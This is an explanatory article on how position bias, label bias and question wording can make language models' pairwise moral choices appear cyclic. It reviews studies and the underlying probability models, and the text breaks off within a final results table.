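# How option order, answer labels and question wording create false cycles in language models' moral preferences

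## Moral choices in pairs and what counts as a cycle

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To learn which moral values a model prioritizes, researchers often give it pairwise forced choices, questions that show two options and require the model to pick one. They then combine its answers about many pairs into a ranking. This works only if the answers are transitive, meaning that if the model picks X over Y and Y over Z, it also picks X over Z. If it picks Z over X instead, the three choices form a preference cycle, and no ranking fits them.

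A cycle can come from inconsistent values or from the form of the question. Models' answers shift with the order of the options, with labels such as 1 and 2 or A and B, and with whether the question asks for the better option or the worse. These shifts can make a model with a consistent ranking appear to have cyclic preferences, and they can also hide a real inconsistency.

### Three wrongs, two at a time

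In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) presented five language models with a set of one-sentence vignettes. In one, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel (the injury). In another, a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team (the betrayal). In a third, a morgue employee eats his pizza off a dead body (the desecration). On a five-point scale of wrongness, human raters gave the injury and the desecration 3.2 each and the betrayal 1.9.

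A model asked repeatedly which of two acts is worse might pick the injury over the betrayal, the betrayal over the desecration, and the desecration over the injury. No ranking fits these choices, because the top act would have to be judged worse than both of the others, and each act is judged worse than only one. Numerical scores don't fit either, since the injury would have to score higher than the betrayal, the betrayal higher than the desecration, and the desecration higher than the injury. Wasson and colleagues use an imagined model that chooses among military targets to show that three verdicts can each sound defensible and still form a cycle, in which case the model can't have reached them by weighing the wrongs on one scale.

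*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats the answers as a graph with an arrow for each preference, so a cycle is a closed loop of arrows. A loop can include more than three options, but if the model has judged every pair, checking each set of three is enough to tell whether any loop exists. For example, four options form a loop if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C also form a loop. If A beats C, then A, C and D do.

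### From answers to probabilities

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the basic quantity is the choice probability, which is the probability that the model picks one option over another under a given prompt. There are two common ways to estimate it.

One method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) had ten versions of Meta's Llama models choose between gambles, using ten random seeds and both presentation orders. This gave 20 answers per pair in each question format, so a gamble chosen 16 times out of 20 has an estimated choice probability of 0.8.

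Wasson and colleagues used the other method, which requires no sampling. They labelled the two situations 1 and 2, told the model to reply with only a number, and read the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as its first token. If "1" gets 0.72 and "2" gets 0.26, the choice probability for the situation labelled 1 is 0.72 / 0.98, or about 0.73. This calculation leaves out little probability, because "1" and "2" together received at least 98 percent of it on average in each of the five models. With the settings fixed, the same prompt gives the same probabilities every time.

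First-token readout records a model's answer before any reasoning, and models that write out their reasoning first sometimes reach a different conclusion. Results obtained this way may therefore not hold for what the same model would decide after deliberating. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which ruled out Anthropic's Claude models.

To turn a probability into a direction of preference, researchers usually say that X beats Y if the model picks X more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010) criticize this rule in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* because it counts probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same preference.

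### Transitivity for probabilities

P(X,Y) is the probability that the model picks X over Y, so P(Y,X) = 1 − P(X,Y). Transitivity has more than one reasonable definition for these probabilities.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(X,Y) and P(Y,Z) are both at least 1/2, then P(X,Z) is also at least 1/2. It depends only on which option in each pair is chosen more often. If no pair is tied, a triple violates the condition exactly when its majority choices form a cycle.

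Strong stochastic transitivity also requires, under the same conditions, that P(X,Z) be at least as large as the larger of P(X,Y) and P(Y,Z). The reasoning is that options two steps apart in a ranking should be at least as easy to tell apart as options one step apart. If P(X,Y) is 0.7 and P(Y,Z) is 0.6, a P(X,Z) of 0.8 meets the requirement. A value of 0.55 does not, even though all three preferences still fit the ranking X, Y, Z.

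In a mixture of rankings, the language model answers each question by drawing a complete ranking of the options at random, with fixed probabilities, and following it. P(X,Y) is then the total probability of the rankings that place X above Y. In any single ranking, at least one and at most two of the statements "X is above Y", "Y is above Z" and "Z is above X" are true, so P(X,Y) + P(Y,Z) + P(Z,X) must lie between 1 and 2. Regenwetter and colleagues note that for up to five options, some mixture fits whenever every triple meets this condition. With six or more, further conditions are needed.

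| P(X,Y) | P(Y,Z) | P(X,Z) | Weak | Strong | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | yes | no | no |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | no | no | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | no | no | no |

The case 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 deserves a closer look. X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X (since P(Z,X) is 0.6), so the majority directions form a cycle. Yet the loop sums to only 1.8. Let X be the injury, Y the betrayal and Z the desecration, and let the model draw one of five equally likely rankings, worst act first:

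- injury, betrayal, desecration
- injury, betrayal, desecration (again, so this ranking has double weight)
- betrayal, desecration, injury
- desecration, injury, betrayal
- desecration, betrayal, injury

The injury ranks above the betrayal in three of the five rankings, the betrayal above the desecration in three, and the desecration above the injury in three. Each answer comes from a consistent ranking, yet the majority preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with draws from one model in place of voters.

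Regenwetter and colleagues conclude from such cases that researchers should abandon weak stochastic transitivity as a model of individual preference, because it confuses variable preferences with intransitive ones. That seems right for testing whether a chooser is ever incoherent. But weak stochastic transitivity is still the condition that matters for publishing a model's moral ranking, because if the majority choices form a cycle, there is no ranking to publish, whatever caused the cycle. People can meet both standards in moral choices. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), the choices of all 28 participants were consistent with a single noisy ranking and also with a mixture of rankings.

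Papers often call the mixture of rankings a "random utility model", but some use the name for a narrower model in which each option has one fixed score plus independent noise of the same shape. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that the narrower model always obeys weak stochastic transitivity. A general mixture can violate it, as the five rankings show.

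### How many cycles chance produces

Three options form three pairs, and each pair can go either way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Six of these are rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A model that chooses at random with equal probability in every pair therefore produces a cycle in a quarter of triples on average.

Seven options contain 35 triples, and choosing by coin flip makes 8.75 of them cyclic on average. A model with three quarters of its triples transitive is therefore no more consistent than coin flips would be on average. Coin flips almost never produce a complete ranking, however. Wasson and colleagues count 2,097,152 possible patterns of choices across the 21 pairs, of which 5,040, or 0.24 percent, are transitive.

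The Kendall–Smith coefficient of consistency, a classical index, has the same problem. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains that it measures departures from transitivity by counting cyclic triples. The coefficient compares this count with the largest possible one, which is 14 for seven options. Coin flips produce 8.75 cyclic triples on average, so their average score is 1 − 8.75/14, or about 0.38, where 1 means no cycles.

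The quarter is only the cycle rate expected from coin flips. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise studies that find intransitivity only when cycles turn up more often than chance predicts, since by that rule someone who answered every question at random would count as transitive. A rate below a quarter shows that the answers aren't purely random, but not that they follow a ranking.

### The preference gap and the logistic function

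The most widely used model of paired choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every option one score and makes the choice probability depend on the difference between two scores. That difference is the preference gap: how strongly the model favours one option over another once one sets the form of the question aside. The logistic function turns a gap d into a probability:

P(X,Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of X − score of Y.

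A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.5 gives 0.62, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. A negative gap gives one minus the probability for the matching positive gap, so −1 gives 0.27. The gap for a given probability P is its log-odds, d = ln(P / (1 − P)), so a probability of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 0.41.

If the injury's score is 0.5 above the betrayal's and the betrayal's is 0.5 above the desecration's, the injury's is 1 above the desecration's, and the three probabilities are 0.62, 0.62 and 0.73. These satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as probabilities in this model always do. Because the gaps add, they must sum to zero around a full loop. If each of three options is chosen over the next with probability 0.6, and the third over the first, the log-odds sum to about 1.2, so no set of scores can produce those probabilities.

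The logistic function suits language models well. A model computes a raw score for every possible token and converts these scores into probabilities. When the probabilities of two tokens are normalised to sum to one, each is the logistic function of the difference between that token's raw score and the other's. Any first-token choice probability therefore converts directly into log-odds. The Bradley–Terry model adds the assumption that each option has one fixed score and that the log-odds for every pair equal the difference between the two options' scores.

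### Artifact, noise and genuine inconsistency

A cycle in the data can have three quite different causes, and they call for different remedies.

Sampling noise is chance variation in the answers a model gives. If we ask the model with gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 about each pair once, its three answers form a cycle about 21 percent of the time, even though it has a perfect ranking. Coin flips would form a cycle 25 percent of the time. With gaps of 2, 2 and 4, the model's rate drops to about 3 percent. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows that, for evenly spaced scores, the expected number of cyclic triples grows only in proportion to the number of options, while the total number of triples grows with the cube of that number. Nearly all the cycles occur among options that are close together in the ranking.

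Repetition reduces this noise, but slowly. With a true probability of 0.6 and 20 answers, the count still falls on the wrong side of one half about 13 percent of the time. Too few answers can also hide a real cycle, so failing to find intransitivity is then weak evidence that the preferences are transitive. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the usual test, so that the researcher assumes a violation and needs enough evidence to reject it. In simulations of the 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 case with 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, this test never wrongly certified the triple as transitive in 2,000 runs. First-token readout avoids sampling noise altogether.

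An artifact is a feature of the answers that comes from the form of the question rather than the content of the options. If a model always answers "1" and sees the injury listed before the betrayal, the betrayal before the desecration, and the desecration before the injury, its choices will form a cycle even if it has no moral preference. Repeating the same questions only makes the cycle look more certain. Researchers can test for an artifact by changing the form of the question and checking whether the chosen option changes too.

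A model's choices can contain artifacts even when they form no cycles. Liu and colleagues measure transitivity separately from whether a model keeps its verdict when the options are swapped. When Mistral-7B, a small open model, compared text summaries, about 95 percent of the five-item sets they sampled contained no cycle, but the model kept its verdict after a swap in only about 60 percent of pairs.

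A cycle shows genuine inconsistency when the content of the options causes it, rather than noise or the form of the question. The best candidate so far comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). They asked seven open-weight models which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, using four wordings, both option orders and random labels. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a strong margin, the old woman rather than the athlete. Across this and three other tasks, a single ranking plus independent noise could not explain the choices in nearly every combination of model and task. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the models behave like mixtures of several rankings.

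Their statistic measures shortfalls from strong stochastic transitivity. A triple can fall short without forming a cycle, so the frequency of shortfalls is not the frequency of cycles. They also repeated the test with wording and order held fixed and again found significant violations. But when the order is fixed, any pull toward the option in a given position remains in every answer.

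## Position and answer label as two separate pulls

Position bias is a pull toward the option in a given place, usually the first or the last, regardless of its content. Label bias is a pull toward an answer symbol such as A or 1, wherever it appears. Some papers call label bias "token bias" or "selection bias". A model can have either, both or neither, but the two look alike in the usual layout, where A is above B.

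### When A always comes first

Suppose a researcher asks a model which act is worse, listing the injury to the squirrel as A and the bake-sale betrayal as B. The model answers A. The researcher then swaps the two descriptions, so that A is now the betrayal, and the model answers A again. It has chosen a different act each time, so the content can't have determined both answers. This pattern is a position lock, but position may not be its cause. A was on the first line both times, so a bias toward the letter A and a bias toward the first line would produce the same answers.

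*PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers multiple-choice questions about research papers. Over 50 questions, it chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. D was always the last option, so these counts can't separate a pull toward the letter from a pull toward the last position. To correct for the imbalance, the developers asked each question three times, moving the option texts among the letters, and took a majority vote. This can weaken the pull toward D, but the cause remains unknown because D is still always last.

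Other tests also can't separate the two pulls. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moves the correct answer through all four positions and acknowledges this limitation. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) also moves the correct answer but always prints (A) first and (D) last, so the position bias it measures may be partly label bias.

### One moral pair in four prompts

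To separate the two pulls, a researcher independently varies which act comes first and which act is labelled A. This 2 by 2 design has four prompts. The table applies it to the injury and the betrayal, and the last three columns show which act each of three imaginary models picks as worse.

| Prompt | First line | Second line | Always picks the first line | Always picks A | Always judges the injury worse |
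|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. injury | B. betrayal | injury | injury | injury |
| Text swap | A. betrayal | B. injury | betrayal | betrayal | injury |
| Label swap | B. injury | A. betrayal | injury | betrayal | injury |
| Line swap | B. betrayal | A. injury | betrayal | injury | injury |

A text swap exchanges the descriptions and leaves the letters in place. A label swap exchanges the letters and leaves the descriptions in place. A line swap moves each description together with its letter.

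The first-line model and the A model choose the same act as each other in the original and in the text swap. In the label swap, however, the first-line model still chooses the injury, now by answering B, while the A model switches to the betrayal. In the line swap, the first-line model switches to the betrayal and the A model still chooses the injury.

Actual models usually combine a preference with some mixture of the two pulls. The simplest description adds them all in log-odds. Let d be the preference gap in favour of the injury, p the pull toward the option on the first line, and l the pull toward the label A. A negative l is a pull toward B.

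| Prompt | Log-odds of picking the injury | With d = 0.5, p = 0.8, l = −0.3 | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | d + p + l | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Text swap | d − p − l | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Label swap | d + p − l | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Line swap | d − p + l | −0.6 | 0.35 |

Averaging all four log-odds gives back d. The two pulls come from differences:

p = (original + label swap − text swap − line swap) / 4

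l = (original + line swap − text swap − label swap) / 4

With only the original and the text swap, a researcher can recover d and the sum p + l, which is 0.5 here, but not p and l separately. The sum can also be zero when p and l are not. If the model has a pull of 0.8 toward the first line and an equal pull toward B, the original and the text swap both give log-odds of 0.5, and the model looks free of bias. The label swap gives log-odds of 2.1, a 0.89 probability of picking the injury, and the line swap gives −1.1, a probability of 0.25.

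The four prompts also test whether the pulls simply add. The original and the text swap print A above B, while the label swap and the line swap print B above A. If the pulls add, both pairs of prompts have the same average, d. If the averages differ, the unusual letter order has changed the preference gap itself.

### Moral Machine dilemmas with small changes to the prompt

The Moral Machine experiment asked people what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do, for example whether to kill its passengers or the pedestrians ahead. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) gave such scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B and had them answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". GPT-4 received 10,000 scenarios, and the other models received 50,000 each. He used the answers to estimate how much more likely each model was to spare a group with one attribute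 than a group with the opposite one. He found that the models broadly shared human preferences for saving people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, and that the two GPT models' preferences were closest to people's overall.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, first repeated this procedure with Llama 2 7B and got almost the same results. When they then replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always answered "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost every estimated preference reversed.

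A model that always answers "(B)" should show no preferences if each kind of victim appears equally often under each label. Oh and Demberg checked the code that generated the scenarios and found no such balance. Where group size varied, picking Case 1 meant saving the larger group in 6,256 scenarios and the smaller in only 2,086. Similar imbalances linked Case 1 with saving pets, the elderly, high-status people, the physically fit and men. A model that always picked Case 2 would have appeared to favour smaller groups by 50 percentage points.

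The imbalance explains less of the original Llama 2 result. With the "Case" labels, the model's valid answers split 53 to 47 in favour of Case 1. If that lean had nothing to do with content, it would produce only about a 3-point apparent preference for larger groups.

Oh and Demberg then generated balanced scenarios and tested more models. Two versions of OLMo, an openly documented model, picked Case 2 in 99 and 96 percent of scenarios. GPT-4 picked Case 2 in 59 percent and Case 1 in 33 percent. The GPT models and Llama 3.1 70B still showed consistent preferences on several attributes, but on many attributes these preferences differed from those Takemoto had reported.

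For four open models, they also measured how often changing the prompt changed the scenario the model chose. The table gives these changes as percentages of valid answers, compared with the original "Case 1, Case 2" prompt.

| Model | Label swap | Text swap | (A) and (B) as labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65 | 52 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 78 | 38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39 | 43 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37 | 19 | 20 |

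A model that chose only by content would score 0 on both the label swap and the text swap. A model that chose only by position would score 0 on the label swap and 100 on the text swap, and one that chose only by label would score 100 on both. Mistral scored 10 on the label swap and 78 on the text swap, which is close to the position pattern. Oh and Demberg attribute these scores to a preference for a specific label, but a model that followed the label would have changed scenario when the labels were swapped.

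Llama 3.1 70B fits neither pattern, since the label swap changed more of its answers than the text swap did. Position and label pulling in opposite directions would produce this, because the two pulls cancel in the text swap and add up in the label swap. Alternatively, printing Case 2 above Case 1 may have disrupted the model's judgement. The line swap would help decide between these explanations, but Oh and Demberg ran only the other three cells of the design.

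Some of the changes are sampling noise, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness. Oh and Demberg don't report how often answers change when the original prompt is repeated exactly. But the noise can't be large for Llama 3.1 70B, since adding a double bar between the instruction and the scenarios changed only 11 percent of its answers.

The models did much better when one case killed the pedestrians and the other spared everyone. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly in 99.7 percent of these questions with the original prompt. Llama 2 7B scored 91 percent with "Case" labels but 53 percent, about chance, with "(A)" and "(B)". When Oh and Demberg printed (B) above (A), its accuracy rose to 93 percent. They suggest that the reordering let the model attend to the content. The additive model could explain the improvement more specifically. A pull toward the last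 line and an equal pull toward B would reinforce each other in the usual layout, where B comes last, and cancel when B comes first.

Across 16 variants of the prompt, which also changed punctuation and wording, Llama 3.1 70B kept the same answer in 12.6 percent of dilemmas, Llama 3 8B in 1.3 percent, and the other two in almost none. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets. Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier claims about language models' moral judgements can't be upheld, and that these models can't do complex moral reasoning.

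The unbalanced scenarios are reason enough to set the published preference scores aside, but the claim about moral reasoning goes further than the evidence. A model's answer flips whenever the pulls of position and label outweigh its preference for one option, which can happen when that preference is real but small. Oh and Demberg also didn't test changed prompts on the GPT models, which Takemoto had found to match people most closely.

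### Earlier surveys that varied the question

Researchers knew about these sensitivities before the Moral Machine rerun. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models the MoralChoice survey, for which they wrote 687 scenarios with a clearly better action and 680 without one. They asked every question in six forms, combining three templates with two option orders. One template asked for A or B, another asked the model to repeat its chosen action word for word, and the third asked whether it preferred one action to the other, yes or no. They sampled five or ten answers per form and averaged the resulting probabilities over all six forms.

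Most models chose the better action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, but several, including GPT-4, still clearly preferred one action in the ambiguous scenarios, with splits of roughly 80 to 20 on average. Three of OpenAI's smallest models answered each question form confidently but were inconsistent across forms, which Scherrer and colleagues traced to the option order and the question template.

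The six forms don't contain the full 2 by 2 design of position and label. In the A-or-B template, changing the order also changes which action is labeled A, so position and label change together. The repeat template has no letters, so position could still affect the choice, but the template also requires a different kind of answer. Averaging over the forms can reduce dependence on any one of them, but it can't show how much of that dependence came from the letter.

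In *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024) completed the design using the MoralChoice scenarios and twelve models. They compared the original prompt with a text swap, a label swap and a line swap, and counted how often each model chose the same action. Position bias raises this score in the label swap, because each action keeps its place, and lowers it in the other two. Label bias raises it in the line swap, because each action keeps its letter. Llama 2 13B tended to answer B in ambiguous scenarios wherever B appeared. Its scores for the label swap and the line swap differed by almost 80 percentage points, so it would have seemed either very consistent or very inconsistent if only one of these swaps had been run.

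Zhou and colleagues also proposed a correction. They measure position bias by how far a model's other two scores diverge from its label-swap score, measure label bias the same way from its line-swap score, and adjust all three scores before averaging them. After this adjustment, average consistency was 84.8 percent in clear scenarios and 60.7 percent in ambiguous ones. The unadjusted scores are safer to rely on because the strength of the adjustment depends on a weight of 0.1 that the researchers chose, and the published formula lowers the text-swap score further even though both biases have already lowered it. The adjusted score also measures only consistency, so it doesn't show which action the model prefers.

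The additive model predicts the difference between clear and ambiguous scenarios. With a preference gap of 0, a pull of 0.8 toward the first line gives the first-listed option a probability of 0.69, so swapping the options reverses the majority choice. With a gap of 3, the favoured option gets 0.98 when it comes first and 0.90 when it comes second, so the majority choice stays the same. Moral dilemmas have small gaps almost by design, so a modest pull distorts choices most in these cases.

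Factual tests show a similar pattern. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites work by Tamba, who tried every answer order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where their accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 percent. Above that range, the models answered correctly in nearly any order, so a model that passes an order test on easy questions may still fail one on dilemmas.

### Whether the letter or the place matters more

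The argument that the letter itself sways a model's choice comes mainly from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 models on three sets of factual questions. Moving every correct answer to A raised LLaMA 30B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, from 53.1 to 68.2 percent. Moving every correct answer to D lowered it to 41.2 percent.

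To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters, so that B could label an option in any position, and then removed the letters altogether. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters or positions of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this was 5.5 points in the usual layout. Shuffling the letters reduced it only to 5.1, while removing them reduced it to 1.0. They concluded that label bias is a primary cause and that position bias exists but is irregular.

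Removing the letters in the second experiment also changed how the models answered. GPT-3.5 had to write out the whole option, and the researchers scored the open models by the probability of each option's text. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the new way of answering. Position bias remained pronounced in LLaMA 30B, Vicuna 33B and Falcon 40B. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, the imbalance grew slightly on two of the three question sets, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that the two pulls had been counteracting each other.

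A factorial experiment avoids this difficulty because it keeps the way of answering fixed and varies order and label separately. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, ran five such experiments in which GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 judged similarity. They found both position and label bias, and the size of both changed with how the question was framed and whether it asked for a justification. Columbia Business School (2025) summarises the order effect as a consistent preference for the first option. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report in *GYROval* that GPT-4 picked the same slot up to 91.67 percent of the time in the 32-prompt design.

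Changing the labels didn't solve the problem. Brucks and Toubia found that uncommon labels reduced label bias in GPT-4 but worsened its position bias, and reduced neither in Llama 3.1. Zhou and colleagues, who used moral questions, also got mixed results. Replacing A and B with C and D raised GPT-3.5's average consistency from 53.9 to 68.8 percent in ambiguous scenarios but lowered it from 78.3 to 43.0 percent in clear ones. Warning models that the options were in random order didn't help much either. The biases remained in tests by Brucks and Toubia and by Zheng and colleagues.

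Work from 2026 makes it look unlikely that either position or label has the stronger effect in every case. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested three models on 400 legal questions, showing them the answer options without the question and moving the correct option through all four slots. The bias was "positional first and token-dependent second", meaning that it mostly stayed with the slot when the letters changed. The balance might be different when models can see the question, because they then have more content to go on.

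*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examined where models put the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. LLaMA models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended toward B, and Gemini models toward B and C. When the researchers removed the letters, the correct answers shifted toward the first position. Removing letters had nearly eliminated the imbalance for GPT-3.5, but here it strengthened a position bias. Both results can be right, because GPT-3.5 was answering questions rather than writing them.

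Newer models still show order effects, though often smaller ones. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) asked models to sort items into ordered categories and always took the most probable answer, which excludes sampling noise. Reversing the order of the category labels changed 8.5 percent of GPT-5.4's answers, the lowest rate in the test, and up to 19.5 percent of other models' answers. Reordering the worked examples in the prompt affected more than 30 percent of answers from Llama 4 Maverick and two DeepSeek models, but fewer than 15 percent from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

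The dispute matters less for a moral survey, because the four prompts can measure both pulls directly for the model and labels in use. A finding that label bias dominates in GPT-3.5 on exam questions doesn't establish which pull dominates when another model compares an injury with a betrayal.

### Where the pulls might come from

One proposed cause of label bias is that some symbols are more common in text. "A" is an ordinary English word and appears more often than "D", so a model may give it a higher probability before considering the options. This would explain a general preference for A, but the observed preferences vary too much for it to be the only cause. In a balanced sample of MMLU questions, Zheng and colleagues found that LLaMA 30B chose A most often and GPT-3.5 chose C. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* found models that avoided D rather than favoured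 A.

A model might also prefer some letters because more of the correct answers in its training data appeared under them. Zheng and colleagues considered this explanation but found no consistent pattern among LLaMA models of different sizes trained on the same data. Showing LLaMA 30B five worked examples changed it from tending to avoid C to tending to choose it. The researchers suspect that the data, the order of training, model size and other settings interact, but they didn't test this. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found preferences shared within model families, which fit a common influence from training somewhat better, though it studied a different task.

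The usual proposed explanation for position bias is that text at the start or end of the prompt has more influence. Recency could favour the last option, but GPT-4 favoured the first option in the similarity experiments, while the OLMo models almost always picked the second case in the driving dilemmas. Recency alone can't explain both results, and an explanation that allows either direction doesn't predict much. None of these experiments manipulated the models' attention, so the evidence for this cause is indirect.

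Chatbots may learn position bias from training on preferences. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models and warns that training could teach it to the chatbots they score. This finding shows that chatbots could learn the bias this way, but not that such training produced the pulls in any particular chatbot.

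How researchers read the answer also matters. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the probability of the first answer token with the answer the model wrote. Where the two disagreed, the written answer was more stable when the options changed order. First-token probabilities that strongly favor "A" may therefore overstate the label bias in a full reply, and this applies to moral rankings built from those probabilities.

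## Asking which option is worse instead of which is better

A researcher who wants to rank two acts can ask which is better or which is worse. These look like mirror images, because anyone who judges the injury worse than the betrayal should also judge the betrayal better than the injury. The choice between the two questions is called question polarity. Turning a "worse" answer into a preference for the option the model didn't pick is called recoding, and it rests on this assumption:

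P(model picks X as better) = 1 − P(model picks X as worse)

If the assumption fails, the same model can produce two different rankings of the same acts. The assumption can fail because the model favors an option for a superficial reason such as its position, because it handles one word less reliably than its opposite, or because the two questions mean different things.

### Recoding reverses a position pull

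Suppose a model has no moral preference and always picks the option on the first line, where the researcher has put the injury. When asked which act is better, the model picks the injury, and the researcher records a preference for the injury. When asked which act is worse, it picks the injury again, and the researcher recodes this answer as a preference for the betrayal. The model's habit of picking the first line therefore looks like a preference for the first act under "better" and against it under "worse".

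The same reversal happens when the model does have a preference. As before, d is the preference gap, here in favour of X, and p is the pull toward the first line, including any pull toward A if A always labels that line. When X comes first, the log-odds are:

- picking X as better: d + p
- picking X as worse: −d + p
- preferring X, after recoding the "worse" answer: d − p

The table adds the prompts in which Y comes first.

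| Question | First line | Log-odds of preferring X | With d = 0.5, p = 0.8 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | X | d + p | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| Better | Y | d − p | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Worse | X | d − p | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Worse | Y | d + p | 1.3 | 0.79 |

A researcher who always lists X first would conclude from the "better" question that the model prefers X, and from the "worse" question that it prefers Y. Switching between the two questions has the same effect on the recoded data as swapping the options. Averaging the results of the two questions, with the options in a single order, therefore gives d, and half their difference gives p.

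Averaging the answers cancels the pull only if it is equally strong under both questions. If p is 0.8 under "better" and 0.2 under "worse", the average is 0.8 instead of 0.5. Brucks and Toubia found that position and label bias both varied in size with the question's framing, so researchers should check whether the pull is equally strong.

A preference for an answer word reverses in the same way. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used this to find out why language models often advise against using a tool. They described a physical problem and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asked models whether using the tool was a wise choice. They used a rule to score each case from −3 to 3 by how much the tool would help, and estimated the score at which each model switched from mostly "No" to mostly "Yes". A high switching point could mean that the model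 is cautious, or just that it is biased toward the word "No".

To separate these, they also asked reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" favours using the tool. After recoding, a preference for "No" raises the switching point in the original wording and lowers it by the same amount in the reversed wording. In four of the 16 models tested, this preference shifted the switching point by 3 to 4 points, and removing it left the switching point within a point of zero. These models had looked cautious mainly because they preferred the word "No". The other twelve still looked cautious after the correction. The task wasn't a moral one, but the same calculation applies to moral questions.

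### When the opposite word is harder

A model might also understand "worse" less reliably than "better". This is easiest to test with factual questions, which have correct answers. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models, with about 1 to 32 billion parameters, to compare quantities such as the lengths of rivers and the populations of cities. Each pair appeared in twelve prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller, and each wording was used with the items in both orders.

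Models tended to be less accurate when asked for the smaller of two items, such as the shorter of two rivers, than when asked for the larger, even though the same fact answers both questions. The gap was smaller in larger models and negligible for Qwen3-32B. Position bias of equal strength under both questions can't explain the gap, because it would lower both accuracies equally.

A harder word that only weakens the model's preference won't reverse a ranking by itself. Suppose the log-odds of preferring X are 1 under "better" and 0.5 under "worse". The model then prefers X with probability 0.73 and 0.62 respectively, so it ranks X first both times. But position bias can overturn the weaker preference more easily, as it does in ambiguous dilemmas.

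A model may also misread the question outright, treating "worse" as "better". If it does this in a fifth of its answers, a true preference of 0.9 appears as 0.74 after recoding (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If it does this in more than half of them, the whole ranking reverses. The reversed ranking contains no cycles, so a transitivity test wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Liu and colleagues measured this kind of agreement in 2024 and called it negation invariance. They asked ten models to compare pairs, asked again with the relation negated, and counted how often the second answer was the opposite of the first. Random answers would score 50 percent on average, and a model that always picked the first option would score 0. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, scores ranged from 39.4 percent, for the small model Phi-3-mini judging the relevance of documents, to 91.1 percent,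 for DeepSeek's V2 chat model putting events in order.

Position bias can't explain all of these failures. If a constant position bias were the only problem, negating the question would change the recoded answer exactly as often as swapping the options does. Two of the results for comparing text summaries and Phi-3-mini's low score don't fit that prediction. The table gives all figures as percentages.

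| Model and task | Same verdict after swapping options | Opposite answer after negating question | Five-item sets without a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, summaries | 76.1 | 48.9 | 91.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, summaries | 59.3 | 84.0 | 86.6 |
| Phi-3-mini, documents | 55.5 | 39.4 | 92.5 |

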